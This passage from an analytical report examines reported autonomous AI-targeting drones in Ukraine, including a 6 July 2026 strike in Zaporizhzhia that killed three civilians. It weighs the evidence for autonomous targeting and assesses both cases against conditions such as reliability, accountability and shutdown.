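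The later inspection also raises the question of whether delegation was necessary. If pilots could fly over the area with working cameras soon afterwards, they might have been able to choose the targets themselves. Jamming may have eased in the meantime, but there is no public report that it did.

Ukrainian officials at the same event said that their government forbids AI to make the final decision to attack, and Glavcom reports that this ban kept the technology from being used more widely. That position may be changing. At the end of July, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, said that Ukraine had been testing a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea in recent months. According to El País (Uruguay), he said the system targeted fuel stores and military equipment and had killed no civilians. Attacks on such targets are far easier to justify than attacks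 on everything in an area.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone had failed to get round a building on its way to the target.

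| What investigators and officials reported finding | What they inferred |
|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no antennas, and the group of about six sent no radio signals | No pilot was controlling them |
| The wreckage contained small Nvidia computers | The computers chose the targets |
| One computer held pictures of the terrain | The drone used them to stay on course |
| Its code showed which objects the developers had trained it to recognise, including propane tanks | This drone was probably heading for the station's propane tanks |

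Each finding leaves some doubt. A drone that follows a programmed route needs no antenna either, as El País (Uruguay) points out, although such a drone would not need an Nvidia computer. But the computer might compare the ground with stored pictures only to navigate. The code is therefore the most important evidence, and the public knows of it only through Ukrainian officials and experts. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers in two other drones were its own. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. The evidence makes autonomous targeting likely, but it is stronger for the series of drones than for the one that killed the civilians.

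Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths, since the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". But according to the Ukrainian account, people also programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station in a city. No public account suggests that the station served a military purpose, and unless the Russian army had good reason to think it did, sending an explosive drone there was an attack on a civilian object, whichever tank the software picked. Anyone could foresee that people would be nearby. The deaths also seem to have resulted from a failure to steer, not from a decision to attack those people. Autonomy may make the last few seconds harder to reconstruct, but people probably made the worst decision in this case.

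| Condition | Near Bakhmut | Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|---|
| A human would be too slow or worse | Unknown, and doubtful if pilots could reach the area | Fails: a petrol station does not move |
| Reliable in these conditions | Unknown | Unknown, but this drone hit a building |
| Someone answers | Unknown: the reports name no officer | Unknown: the reports name no officer |
| Targets | Fails: whatever the drones found | Fails: apparently civilian objects |
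| Area | Meets, on Kokhanovskyy's account | Fails: one small site, but with civilians around it |
| Duration | Unknown, apart from the battery | Unknown, apart from the battery |
| Number of actions | Meets if each drone could attack only once | Meets: the drone could explode only once |
| Changes to the task | Unknown | Unknown |
| Shutdown | No remote shutdown; automatic shutdown unknown | No remote shutdown; automatic shutdown unknown |

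According to Homeland Security News Wire, neither case appears to involve a weapon that learns during use, but no public account describes what either system could change about its own task. The unit near Bakhmut may have had test results and a named officer that it never made public, so an outsider should not conclude from an unknown entry that it had neither. For the officer about to launch, however, an unknown entry counts as a failure, because the drone will act whether or not anyone has found the answer.
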